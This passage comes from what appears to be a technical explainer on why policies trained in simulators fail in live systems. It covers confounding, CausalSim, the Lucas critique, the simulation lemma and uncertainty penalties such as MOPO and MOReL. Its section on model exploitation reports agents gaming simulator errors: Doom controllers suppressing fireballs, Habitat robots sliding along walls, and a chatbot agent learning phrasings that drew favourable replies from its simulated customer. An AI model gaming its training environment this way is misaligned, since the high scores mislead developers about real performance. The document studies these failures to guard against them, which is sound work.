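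These tests cover only worlds with a finite number of states and no randomness. They also need the true machine as a reference, so an engineer who can't copy the live system can't run them in full. But a check based on Vafa and colleagues' compression test needs no further access to the live system. If the engineer knows that an update clears everything that earlier restarts left behind, updating a running server after one restart or after two must lead to the same state. A simulator that responds differently in the two cases is wrong. The check can't prove a simulator right, because one in which the server never fails would also pass.

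## Why can a simulator that fits its data mislead a new policy?

A simulator's accuracy on its log is an average over the situations and actions in the log, and the policy that produced the log determined how often each appears. A new policy changes those frequencies. If it leads to situations or actions that never occurred under the old policy, the simulator's predictions for them are guesses. This is a problem of coverage, the extent to which the data include the situations and actions that will occur under a policy.

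A simulator can also be wrong about situations that the log covers well. This happens when the old policy chose its actions for reasons that are missing from the log and that also affected the results. Statisticians call this confounding, and it needs a different remedy from poor coverage.

### When the new policy leaves the data

The simplest procedure is to collect one batch of transitions, fit a simulator to it and compute a policy π̂ that does well there. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on how badly this can turn out. Let C(π) be the expected total cost of policy π in the live system, so that lower is better. Then for any other policy π′,

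C(π̂) ≤ C(π′) + e + ½ [c(π̂) + c(π′)] H ε.

Here e is the amount by which π′ outperforms π̂ in the simulator, which is small if the planning went well. The simulator's average prediction error on the training data is ε, and H is a constant that depends on the range of costs and the weight given to later costs.

The factor c(π) measures coverage. Each pair of a state and an action has a ratio, which is the share of steps π spends on that pair divided by the pair's share of the data, and c(π) is the largest of these ratios. If π spends a fifth of its steps on a pair that makes up one in a thousand log entries, c(π) is at least 200. If the log has no entries for that pair, c(π) is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, however small the error on the training data.

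The term c(π′) is unavoidable, because no method can compete with a policy that operates mostly where there are no data. The main problem is c(π̂), which depends on a policy that doesn't exist until the data have been collected. It is also likely to be large, because where data are scarce, the simulator may badly underestimate the cost of an action, and a policy that minimizes simulated cost will then choose that action.

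Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to keep returning to the live system. In each round, half of the new transitions come from running the current policy there. The other half come from a fixed source of exploration data, such as an expert's demonstrations. The engineer adds both to everything collected so far, refits the simulator and computes the next policy. For the best policy from all the rounds, the bound becomes

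C(π̂) ≤ C(π′) + ē + c(π′) H (ε_model + ε_regret),

where ē is the average planning shortfall over the rounds. The term ε_model is the lowest average error that any simulator of the chosen type could reach on the combined data. The term ε_regret is the extra error from having to fit each simulator before the later data arrived, and with a suitable fitting method it shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. The factor c(π̂) has gone, because the policies' own behaviour is now in the data.

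The exploration data still have to cover what a good policy does, and the agent has to run unfinished policies in the live system, where they can make mistakes. Some simulator of the chosen type also has to fit the combined data. Ross and Bagnell guarantee that either the loop finds a good policy or no simulator of that type has a low error, in which case the engineer needs a better type.

The second outcome can be hard to recognize. Suppose the engineer of the example server uses a table that contains only "up" and "down". Once the data come from an agent that never updates, the table correctly predicts that constant restarting loses points. The best long-run policy in the table is to leave the server alone and earn nothing, although regular updates would make restarting worthwhile. The loop has corrected the table's forecast for one policy, but it hasn't revealed the counter. From the logged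 outcomes alone, the engineer can't easily tell whether the table is badly chosen or the server really is random.

Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls, so the "real" system was itself a simulator. The single-batch method learned to hover well with only one of three sources of exploration data, whereas the loop did well with all three and eventually beat the expert controller. An earlier method that used the expert's data only in the first round improved at first and then stalled. Li and colleagues used a similar loop in CyGIL, alternating between emulator and simulator. Their ten days of random actions show that data can be of little help when they come from the wrong situations.

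Data from the current policy alone are not enough to correct a simulator. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, give the example of a store that keeps ordering the same quantity and selling out. The retailer learns that every unit sold, but not whether a larger order would have sold too. If demand has risen since the simulator was calibrated, refitting it on these sales will never reveal the rise. Parikh and colleagues prove that when the outcome of an untried action keeps drifting, the loss relative to the best fixed policy can grow with the square of the number of periods.

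Trying the larger order costs money if demand hasn't changed, and the paper proves that no method can detect a hidden change in demand at no cost. In its simulation of a fleet of vending machines, experiments were only sometimes worth their cost. When wrong orders cost little, no strategy beat the original policy by more than a few percent. When they were expensive and demand shifted at only a few machines, refitting on the current policy's data did best. Randomized experiments on a sample of machines did best in most scenarios where demand shifted at many machines.

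### When the log omits the reason for an action

Consider a different server, with no counter. A restart succeeds 95% of the time under light load and 40% of the time under heavy load. The operators know this and make 90% of their restarts under light load, but the log records only the restarts and their results. The success rate in the log is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895.

A simulator fitted to this log predicts that 89.5% of restarts succeed. Now an agent takes over that restarts the server regardless of load, and the load is heavy half the time. Its success rate is

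0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.675.

The simulator estimates P(up | restart) from the log, which is the chance of success given that an operator decided to restart. The agent needs P(up | do(restart)), where "do" is the standard notation for an action imposed from outside, whatever the circumstances. The two differ because, in the log, the decision to restart is a sign that the load is light. The log contains plenty of restarts under both kinds of load, so the error doesn't come from a lack of coverage.

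More data of the same kind makes the engineer more confident in a wrong figure. The 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way with 100 logged restarts and 0.6 points with 10,000, but the figure is still 22 points too high for the agent. Adding the agent's own restarts to the old log only blends the two success rates. If each supplies half of the entries, the simulator predicts 78.5%, which is wrong for both the operators and the agent.

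Recording the load solves the problem. The table then has separate rows for 95% and 40%, and the engineer can weight them by how often the agent will meet each kind of load. An agent trained in this simulator can also learn to wait for light load.

If nobody can measure the load, the operators can randomize some of the restarts, for example by flipping a coin to decide whether to restart. The coin flip doesn't depend on the load, so the random restarts succeed 67.5% of the time. About 340 of them would be enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points, but they would cause about 75 more failures than the same number of restarts timed by the operators. The rate is also only an average, so it is correct for an agent that ignores the load but not for one that restarts only at night, when the load may be lighter.

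### Replaying network traces

Network researchers often test a new algorithm by trace-driven simulation. They simulate only the part of the system they want to change, and replay a recorded trace for everything else. This assumes that the trace would have been the same under the new algorithm.

Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, show how this fails for video streaming. A streaming player downloads a video in short chunks, and an adaptive bitrate algorithm chooses the quality of each one. The usual simulator replays the download speeds from an old session and computes how many seconds of video the player has in reserve:

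b′ = max(0, b − s/c) + T,

where b is the reserve before the download, s the size of the chunk, c the recorded speed and T the chunk's playing time. But the speed depends partly on the size of the chunk. A connection takes time to discover how fast it can send, so small chunks may finish before it reaches full speed. Suppose a four-megabit chunk arrived at two megabits per second. The replay would deliver a one-megabit chunk in half a second, but if so short a download only reaches one megabit per second, it really takes a full second.

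Alomar and colleagues used data from Puffer, a public research streaming service that randomly assigns each session to an algorithm. The data cover five algorithms, more than 230,000 sessions and 56 million chunks from July 2020 to June 2021. When the researchers simulated an algorithm called BBA on traces from another, BOLA2, the predicted reserves were more like those of BOLA2's users than BBA's. A neural network trained on the same data to predict each step produced the same error.

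CausalSim separates the trace into two causes:

mₜ = F(aₜ, uₜ).

Here mₜ is the recorded speed, aₜ the algorithm's choice and uₜ the hidden condition of the network, such as the capacity of its slowest link. To simulate a new algorithm, CausalSim estimates uₜ from the old session and then computes the speed the new choice would have produced under the same conditions.

Each step of a log shows the result of only one choice, so the log alone can't separate the effect of the choice from the effect of the network. Randomly assigning the algorithms makes this possible because it gives the hidden conditions the same distribution for every algorithm. Any systematic difference in speed must then come from the algorithms' choices. In the simplest case, speed is the product of a factor for the choice and a factor for the network. Suppose one algorithm always picks low quality and averages 2 megabits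 per second, while another always picks high quality and averages 3. High quality then multiplies the speed by 1.5, so a session that reached 4 megabits per second with low quality would have reached 6 with high.

Alomar and colleagues prove that this kind of recovery works more generally under four conditions:

- The trace is a sum of r products of this kind, for some small number r.
- For each choice, the hidden factors can be worked out from the trace.
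- Every step has at least r measurements.
- The trial includes at least r algorithms for every possible choice, and they behave differently enough.

Because of the last condition, the theorem covers at most four possible choices when there are four algorithms to learn from. The working version of CausalSim therefore replaces the algebra with neural networks and loses the guarantee. One network estimates the hidden condition, and a second uses the estimate to predict the next step. A third is trained to identify from the estimate which algorithm produced the session. Training adjusts the first network so that the second predicts accurately and the third fails, because a correct estimate of the hidden condition should contain no information about the algorithm.

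Both versions still assume that the algorithm's choices don't change the hidden conditions. That is reasonable for one viewer's video player. It fails for a routing policy, which moves the traffic to a different path with different conditions. It would also fail for the restarts if users responded to each one by resending their requests, which would raise the load.

To test CausalSim, the researchers left one algorithm out of the data and predicted its results from data on the other four. They did this for three algorithms and compared the predicted share of time that viewers spent waiting with the true share.

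| Simulator | Error in predicted stalling |
|---|---|
| CausalSim | 2–28% |
| Replayed speeds with a handwritten player model | 49–68% |
| Neural network without causal correction | 29–187% |

CausalSim ranked two algorithms with nearly equal results in the wrong order. In about 30% of the pairs of old and new algorithms, the ordinary neural network predicted the reserves slightly better than CausalSim did. In most of these pairs, the two algorithms made similar choices, so there was little bias to remove.

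The researchers also tested the method on live viewers. An algorithm called BOLA1 had stalled 82% more than BBA on Puffer. They used CausalSim to try more than 150 settings of the two algorithms in two days. CausalSim predicted that BBA would stall 58% more than a retuned BOLA1, while the replay simulator predicted that the retuned BOLA1 would stall 34% more than BBA. On Puffer, BBA stalled 43% more than the retuned BOLA1, so an engineer relying on the replay simulator would have discarded the better algorithm. This was a single deployment, though, and because the viewers had changed since the original trial, only the comparison between algorithms is meaningful, not the absolute figures.

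In some systems, replay makes no sense. Alomar and colleagues simulated a load balancer that sends jobs of unknown size to eight servers of unknown speed, so the time a job took on a slow server isn't the time it would take on a fast one. CausalSim's median error in predicting processing times was 24%, compared with 124% for the ordinary neural network. The data were synthetic and came from 16 assignment policies, far more variety than most operators could collect.

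### What can safely stay fixed

Correcting for the old policy isn't always worthwhile. *Online Causal Configuration for Networked Systems via Doubly Robust Steady-State Learning* (2026) compared methods for choosing settings on two recorded traces, using a model to supply the results of untried settings. A causal method lost less than a simpler correction that only reweights the data when measurement and deployment conditions differed greatly. When the conditions were similar, a greedy method that used the raw measurements did better on both traces.

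Another approach is to replay only what the policy can't affect. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) did this at Amazon for policies that decide how much stock to order. Their simulator replays past demand, prices and delivery times, and recomputes orders, deliveries and stock under the new policy. They trained a model on the simulated results to forecast total deliveries, and compared it with the same model trained on real data from earlier policies.

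Two past deployments supplied the true results. In the first, with about 20,000 products, the simulated data reduced the forecast error by 1 to 3 percentage points. In the second, with about 100,000 products, the reduction was 12.5 to 19 points. The average error for forecasts two weeks ahead, for example, fell from 27.8% to 15.3%. Simulated data from the new policy were therefore more useful than real data from another policy, even though the simulator was far from perfect. In the first deployment, an extra unit in a simulated order corresponded to only about 0.7 of a unit in the real one. The simulation was more accurate for products that had already run under the new policy.

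Simulated users of chatbots can also depend on the old policy through the labels used to train them. Developers often label each recorded conversation by how it ended, such as "the user bought something", and train a language model to play a user with a given label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a shop that has two items. Customers buy the first item 80% of the time when the agent recommends it, and the second 20%. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded conversations have the label "bought". A new agent that always recommends the first item would sell to 80% of real customers. In the simulator it sells to only 50%, because half of the simulated users are given the label "bought" before the agent recommends anything.

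Tennenholtz and colleagues propose conditioning the simulated user only on facts that precede the conversation, such as low patience, or on a mood that the simulator updates at each turn based on the conversation so far. They also suggest giving the simulator a description of the new agent's policy. With either of the first two approaches, an impatient user can still become angry, but only if the agent gives them a reason to.

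### When people respond to the policy

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas described a form of the problem that even a complete log would not solve. Governments used statistical models of the economy to simulate new policies. Such a model has the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x the government's actions, ε a random shock and θ a set of numbers fitted to past data. Lucas's argument is short. The numbers in θ summarize how people and firms make decisions. Their best decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, so it changes θ, and a simulation that keeps the old θ is wrong.

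Lucas's example of a tax credit for investment shows how large the error can be. A firm that expects the credit to end next year brings investments forward to catch it, while a firm that expects it to be permanent has no reason to hurry. Economists had estimated the effect as if each credit were permanent. Using plausible interest and depreciation rates, Lucas calculated that introducing a credit that comes and goes often would have about seven times the estimated effect. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts one, the effect was about 4.5 times the estimate. These illustrative figures come from a simple model in which firms adjust within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic delay to reduce them somewhat.

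The best-known case is the relation between inflation and output. Suppose producers raise output when the price of their own product rises, but can't immediately tell whether all prices have risen too. Surprise inflation then increases output. As long as average inflation stays constant, the data show a stable relation between inflation and output, and a simulator fitted to them predicts that permanently higher inflation will permanently increase output. But once producers expect the higher inflation, it no longer surprises them and the gain disappears.

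Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term, but denied that this was evidence for their policy simulations. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations in response to recent errors, which keeps forecasts accurate while the old policy lasts but doesn't show what would happen under a new one. Randomizing also has limits, because a government that introduced tax credits at random could accurately measure how firms respond to unpredictable credits, but firms may respond differently to credits they can anticipate.

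The same can happen on a server with human users. If an agent restarts the server at 2 a.m. every night, people may learn to run their long jobs earlier, which would raise the evening load above anything in the log. Lucas's solution was to model θ as a function of the policy. He thought this could work only for policies that follow a settled rule people understand, because otherwise nobody can tell what people expect.

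### What a robust agent must have learned

In all of these failures, the simulator captures correlations but not causes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent can't cope with a wide enough range of changes without learning what causes what.

The environment is a causal Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each variable given its causes. A change to the environment can be a local intervention, which sets a variable to a new value or alters its value by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables. It can also be a mixture of interventions, such as forcing heavy load with probability 0.3 and doing nothing otherwise. If we know an agent's best policy for every such mixture, we can work out the arrows and probabilities for all the variables that affect the agent's reward.

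The proof uses the points where the agent's decision changes. Take an agent that only predicts whether a scheduled restart will succeed, can't see the load, and earns a point for being right. We tell it that we'll force light load with probability q, and otherwise make the restart fail. The chance of success is 0.95q, so the best agent switches from predicting failure to predicting success when q passes 0.526. Somebody who sees only the value of q at which the agent switches can divide 0.5 by 0.526 to recover the 95%. If we instead force heavy load with probability q and otherwise make the restart succeed, the agent switches at 0.833, which gives the 40%.

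Even an imperfect agent's policies determine an approximate causal model if its expected reward is always within δ of the best possible. For small δ, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ. Weak causal links may be impossible to recover. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with a small loss.

The conditions are strict:

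- The agent does well under every mixture of local interventions, on every variable in the environment.
- Some change in the environment alters the best decision.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, only the reward.
- The probabilities are not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, which is why the theorem holds for "almost all" environments.

The agent is also told which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that isn't told would need to learn at least the same things. The third condition excludes ordinary Markov decision processes, so the result doesn't cover an agent that restarts a server itself. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this condition. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) later proved a version of the result for agents whose actions affect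 their environment.

Here, an agent has "learned" a causal model if its policies contain the same information as one. It need not store the model in any recognizable form. The theorem does not cover an agent that has to handle only a few kinds of change. Richens and Everitt expect such an agent to need some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

The theorem limits what any training method can learn from a log. The operators' log shows an 89.5% success rate but doesn't record the load, so it fits a server whose restarts depend heavily on load just as well as one where every restart has an 89.5% chance of success regardless of load. An agent that has to stay accurate when the load changes must behave differently on these two servers, but it cannot determine from the log which one it has.

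## How do small simulator errors become large losses?

Poor coverage and confounding both leave errors in a simulator. These errors may be tiny at any single step, but their effects can build up into large losses over the many steps an agent takes. Small errors can also lead to large losses because training favours the policies that score best in the simulator, which tend to be those whose scores the errors inflate.

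### How errors build up over many steps

Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that if a model is accurate enough, every policy's score in it is close to its score in the real system. They called this the simulation lemma. Later researchers usually state it in a simpler form that takes only a few lines to derive.

Suppose the live system and the simulator have the same states and give the same rewards, between 0 and 1 point a step. They differ only in their transition probabilities. The transition error δ is the most probability that the simulator puts in the wrong place for any state and action:

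δ = max ½ Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)|,

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and the maximum over s and a. Statisticians call this measure total variation distance. If an action works 60% of the time and the simulator has it working 61% of the time, the error for that action is 0.01.

Now take a single policy. Let V(s) be its expected discounted total from state s in the live system and V̂(s) the same in the simulator. Each is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

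V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) V̂(s′),

where the policy's choice of action is already built into the probabilities. Subtracting one line from the other removes the rewards. Adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) V(s′) then splits the difference in two:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

The first sum is the effect of one wrong step. The simulator has moved at most δ of the probability from some next states to others. A state is worth at least 0 and at most 1/(1 − γ), the discounted total from earning 1 point at every step forever. The move therefore changes the sum by at most δ/(1 − γ). The second sum is an average of the gaps that remain from the next step onwards. If D is the largest gap from any state, this average is at most D. So

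D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γD,

and solving for D gives the lemma:

D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)².

The quantity 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps that count towards the score. It appears squared because an error can occur at any step and can make every later step wrong too.

If δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the two scores differ by at most 0.9 points out of a possible 10. If γ rises to 0.99, the lemma only limits the difference to 99 points out of a possible 100, so it guarantees almost nothing.

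### Why the bound is a worst case

In a 2026 lecture at the University of Washington, Jamieson gives the lemma as an exact equation instead of a bound. For the value of a starting state s₀, it amounts to

V(s₀) − V̂(s₀) = Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ Ê[ Σ (P(s′ | sₜ) − P̂(s′ | sₜ)) V(s′) ],

where Ê is the average over runs in the simulator. The gap is thus a sum of one-step errors along the simulated runs, each weighted by the live value of the states it affects. To come near the bound, the simulator would have to make the largest possible error at every step, always confuse the best states with the worst, and always err in the same direction. Most errors confuse states of similar value, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

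Even the worst simulator cannot reach the 99 points, because the derivation counts some errors more than once. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it lets the simulator misplace another δ of the probability at every step, although after 100 steps at 1% there would be none left to misplace. They track the overlap instead, meaning the share of probability on which the two systems still agree. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, which for a 1% error is 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. When the rewards are equal, their bound is

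D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

This gives 0.83 points out of 10 for γ = 0.9 and 49.7 out of 100 for γ = 0.99. Nobody can improve on it without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of systems that reach it exactly. For example, a server might earn 1 point a step and never fail in the simulator, while the live server has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently at each step. With γ = 0.99, the simulated server is worth 100 points and the live one about 50.

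If the live server instead came back after one step, the transition error would still be 0.01, but the loss would be only about 1 point. A developer can therefore infer little about the loss from δ without also knowing which errors are irreversible.

The lemma bounds the difference between one policy's scores in two systems, but a developer wants to know how much worse the policy that looks best in the simulator is than the truly best one. That shortfall can be up to twice the bound, because the simulated score may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one. For γ = 0.99, the limit is then 99.5 points out of 100, which again rules out almost nothing.

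The lemma also uses the largest error in any state, whereas a test on logged data measures the average error. The table that gave every restart a 0.85 chance of success looks accurate on average, but its error is 0.85 in the state just before a failure.

### Every imperfect simulator ranks some policies wrongly

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, if policies can choose each action with any probability, a simulator must either rank all of them exactly right, give them all the same score, or score at least one worse policy above a better one. The same is true within the set of policies that are close to the best. So even a developer who would accept wrong scores can't assume that, across a large set of policies, the better of any two will get the higher score.

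The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some small change raises the score in the simulator and lowers it in the live system, the simulator misranks the policies before and after the change. If no policy has such a change, every improvement in one system is an improvement in the other, and both systems rank the policies in the same order.

That pair may differ by a trivial amount, so the paper also works out when serious reversals are impossible. Let ε be the largest reversal the developer will tolerate. A serious reversal is a pair that the live system ranks one way by more than ε points and the simulator ranks the other way by more than ε points. There are none if the effective horizon is at most

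H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With a tolerance of 1 point and a transition error of 0.01, this safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.0001 extends it to 101 steps, so a simulator that is 100 times as accurate lets the agent plan only about nine times as far ahead. Like the lemma, this result assumes a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see.

### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

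Training selects policies that score highly in the simulator, whether their scores come from real skill or from simulator errors. It therefore tends to find policies that the simulator overrates. Misranking these policies would do little harm if training rarely came across them.

Suppose ten policies are all equally good, with a true success rate of 0.50. The simulator's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.65 on average. With a hundred policies it will be about 0.75, and with a thousand about 0.82. The policy with the highest estimate still succeeds half the time in the live system. The more policies the developer compares, the more the simulator tends to overestimate the one that scores highest, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

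Running the winner for more episodes in the same simulator won't correct this, because more episodes average out random variation but not an error that recurs in every episode. The developer needs a test whose errors are independent of those that affected the choice of winner, such as a trial in the live system.

Selection is still useful when the policies really differ. Suppose their true success rates also vary with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest-scoring of a hundred policies will then score about 0.85 in the simulator and have a true success rate of about 0.68. That is far better than the average policy, but well below its simulator score.

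In actual training, simulator errors can matter less or more than this sum implies. Similar policies share most of their errors, so a thousand slight variations give the simulator far fewer than a thousand chances to be wrong. But each update moves the policy towards whatever raised its simulated score, rather than at random, so training can follow an error and enlarge its effect. Researchers call it model exploitation when a policy scores well in a simulator by relying on the simulator's errors.

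### Fireballs that never come

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) is the best-known early demonstration. It used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained neural networks to predict what happens next, including whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller using only those predictions.

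In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting. If a fireball began to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the actual game. The controller also received the prediction network's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state.

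To counter this, they made the simulator more random. A setting called temperature determines how widely the network's predictions vary, and they trained a controller at each of five temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random scores 210 in the game, so the controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the controller didn't need an exploit because the simulated monsters never fired, whatever it did. Higher temperatures add randomness, which makes an exploit unreliable if it depends on the simulator responding in one precise way. Too much randomness makes the simulated task so hard that the controller learns less (last row).

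The scores varied a lot between episodes, with a standard deviation of 556 for the best result, but the difference between 193 and 1,092 is far too large to be due to chance. Choosing the right temperature also required scores from the real game, because a developer with only the simulated scores would have picked 0.10. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes such an agent as optimizing against the quirks of a neural network.

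### Sliding along the walls of a scanned laboratory

Agents can also exploit errors in hand-written simulators. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) made 3D scans of a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements and loaded the scans into a simulator called Habitat. Nine navigation agents attempted the same routes in the simulator and on a real wheeled robot, for a total of 810 runs. Nearly all the agents reached their goals almost every time in the simulator, but their success rates on the robot varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18.

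One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. An agent that drove into a wall slid along it, and the agents had learned to take shortcuts this way. The real robot stops when it touches something. The scan recorded the room accurately, but the simulator's designers wrote the rule for what happens on contact.

Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and different amounts of noise in the robot's movements. The best combination had no noise, like the original simulator, but had sliding turned off. It raised the correlation for success to 0.844, and the correlation for a score that also rewards short routes from 0.603 to 0.875. These figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the best of the 22 combinations using the same robot runs that they then compared it with. Sliding is still clearly a physical error, regardless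 of the correlations.

Sliding clearly made the simulator a poor predictor of how agents would perform on the robot, but it is less clear that training with sliding made the agents worse. The three agents trained with it scored between 0.70 and 0.80 in the original simulator and between 0.58 and 0.64 on the robot. Among the agents that used only a colour camera, the one trained with sliding scored 0.61 on the robot, while the two trained without it scored 0.33 and 0.44. Those two had also trained with noisy movements, so the difference may not be due to sliding alone.

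Sliding remained Habitat's default. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) examined the public code of several later methods and found that all but one had turned sliding off. The exception, FGPrompt, trained and tested its agents with sliding on.

### Exploits in learned video and language simulators

Robotics researchers now train policies in models that generate video of the results of a robot's actions. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that models trained on human demonstrations often produce "hallucinated success". Because most demonstrations go well, the model shows the robot picking up an object that a real gripper would have missed. When the researchers trained a policy further inside such a model, the policy began to exploit these mistakes, and its success rate on the real robot fell. The researchers trained their own model on a robot's unsupervised play, which included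 many slips, collisions and missed grasps. Policies trained in that model improved.

Exploitation didn't always ruin a policy. In several runs, a policy learned actions that earned high rewards in the video model but made no sense in reality, and it often still worked well on the robot. The researchers suggest that the policy had also learned something useful, and that the situations that would have triggered the bad actions never came up. But with long training, real success could fall while the simulated score kept rising. They recommend using real trials to decide when to stop training early.

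*WoVR* (2026) likewise warns that false successes push reinforcement learning towards the model's systematic errors, and it limits how training uses the generated video. *HaWMPO* (2026) also accounts for hallucinations in training. Its target environment was LIBERO, a set of robot tasks in a conventional simulator. A policy that began with a 48.7% success rate reached 56.8% after training in a video model with an existing method, WMPO, 60.9% with a version of WoVR that omitted part of the original procedure, and 63.7% with HaWMPO. On a physical two-armed robot, *GroundedDream* (2026) found that training in an uncorrected video model raised success by an average of 8 percentage points over four tasks, compared with 20 points when the model's physics was corrected first. A policy can therefore still improve in an exploitable simulator, but by less than it might if the simulator's errors were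 corrected or training accounted for them.

Agents that talk to people can exploit a simulated person. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained two customer-service agents with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The customer's temperature was set to 0.1 for one agent, which makes the customer's replies predictable, and to 1.0 for the other. The agent trained at 0.1 earned higher rewards in training, and sooner. The researchers then tested both agents with GPT-4.1 playing the customer instead. On retail tasks, the score of the agent trained at 0.1 peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other agent's score stayed stable or improved, and eventually became the higher of the two.

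The first agent's score never fell while DeepSeek-V3.2 was still playing the customer, so a test in the training simulator would not have revealed the problem. The researchers think the agent had learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from that particular model. A real database recorded the results of the agent's actions, so it couldn't achieve a false success through conversation alone, unlike the ALFWorld agent whose "put" command worked only in the simulator. GPT-4.1 is also a simulated customer, so the experiment doesn't show how either agent would do with people.

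### Penalizing uncertain steps

The usual defence is to make the agent avoid situations where the simulator is likely to be wrong. *MOPO* (2020) does this by deducting points from the simulated reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a).

Here u estimates the simulator's error for an action in a state, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Jamieson's equation implies that, with rewards between 0 and 1, a transition error of u at one step can raise the simulated score by at most γu/(1 − γ). If λ = γ/(1 − γ) and u is never smaller than the true error, the penalty subtracts at least as much as the error can add. The penalized score is then never higher than the real one, so a policy can't gain by exploiting the simulator. *MOPO* proves that the resulting policy does about as well as any policy that keeps to states and actions where u is small.

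*MOReL* (2020) instead cuts off the simulated run when a detector labels the agent's combination of state and action as unknown. The agent then enters an extra state called HALT, which it can't leave and which carries a large penalty. Kearns and Singh had used a similar extra state in 2002 to represent everything their agent hadn't yet explored. Their agent could act in the real environment, so it also planned routes to the unknown states to learn about them. MOReL's agent has only a fixed log, so it can't explore them. CyGIL's deduction of 8 points per computer for an unrecorded action is a crude version of MOReL's approach.

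Both methods have successors. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trains policies for real robots with a penalty like MOPO's. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the simulated run at an unreliable step and gives no further reward, but omits MOReL's large penalty. Ending the run discourages the agent from taking such steps only if it would have gained points by continuing. On the example server, where the agent loses points for failures and updates, it might learn to seek unreliable steps to avoid further losses. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) trains a video model to estimate its confidence in each small part of every frame.

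A penalty large enough to provide the guarantee can make the agent too cautious. With γ = 0.99, λ in the argument above is 99, so an error of 0.01 would cancel almost all of a step's reward. The agent would avoid nearly everything the simulator doesn't predict perfectly. Developers therefore choose a smaller λ by trial and error, so the guarantee no longer holds. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this takes careful tuning and that the penalty may limit exploration when the agent returns to the real environment.

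### When the simulator is confidently wrong

The guarantee also requires u to be at least as large as the true error, which nobody knows. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that MOPO relies on a heuristic in practice. The developer trains several models, called an ensemble, on the same data, and each predicts a range of outcomes. MOPO uses the widest range to measure uncertainty. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), MOReL's detector labels an action unknown when the models' predictions differ by more than a set threshold.

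A model can predict a wide range of outcomes because the system is random, even if the predicted odds are exactly right. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) makes the related point that the variance across an ensemble of models mixes real randomness with uncertainty about how the system works. An agent that avoids high variance may therefore reject a gamble that is well understood and worth taking.

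The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because models trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction, and then there is no penalty. If the operator of the example server always updated it after three restarts, every model in the ensemble would predict that a fourth restart would succeed. If the models' only input is "up" or "down", the fourth restart doesn't look unusual, because restarting a running server is among the most common entries in the log. Confounding can also lead all the models to the same wrong prediction, because they learn their success rates from the same biased log.

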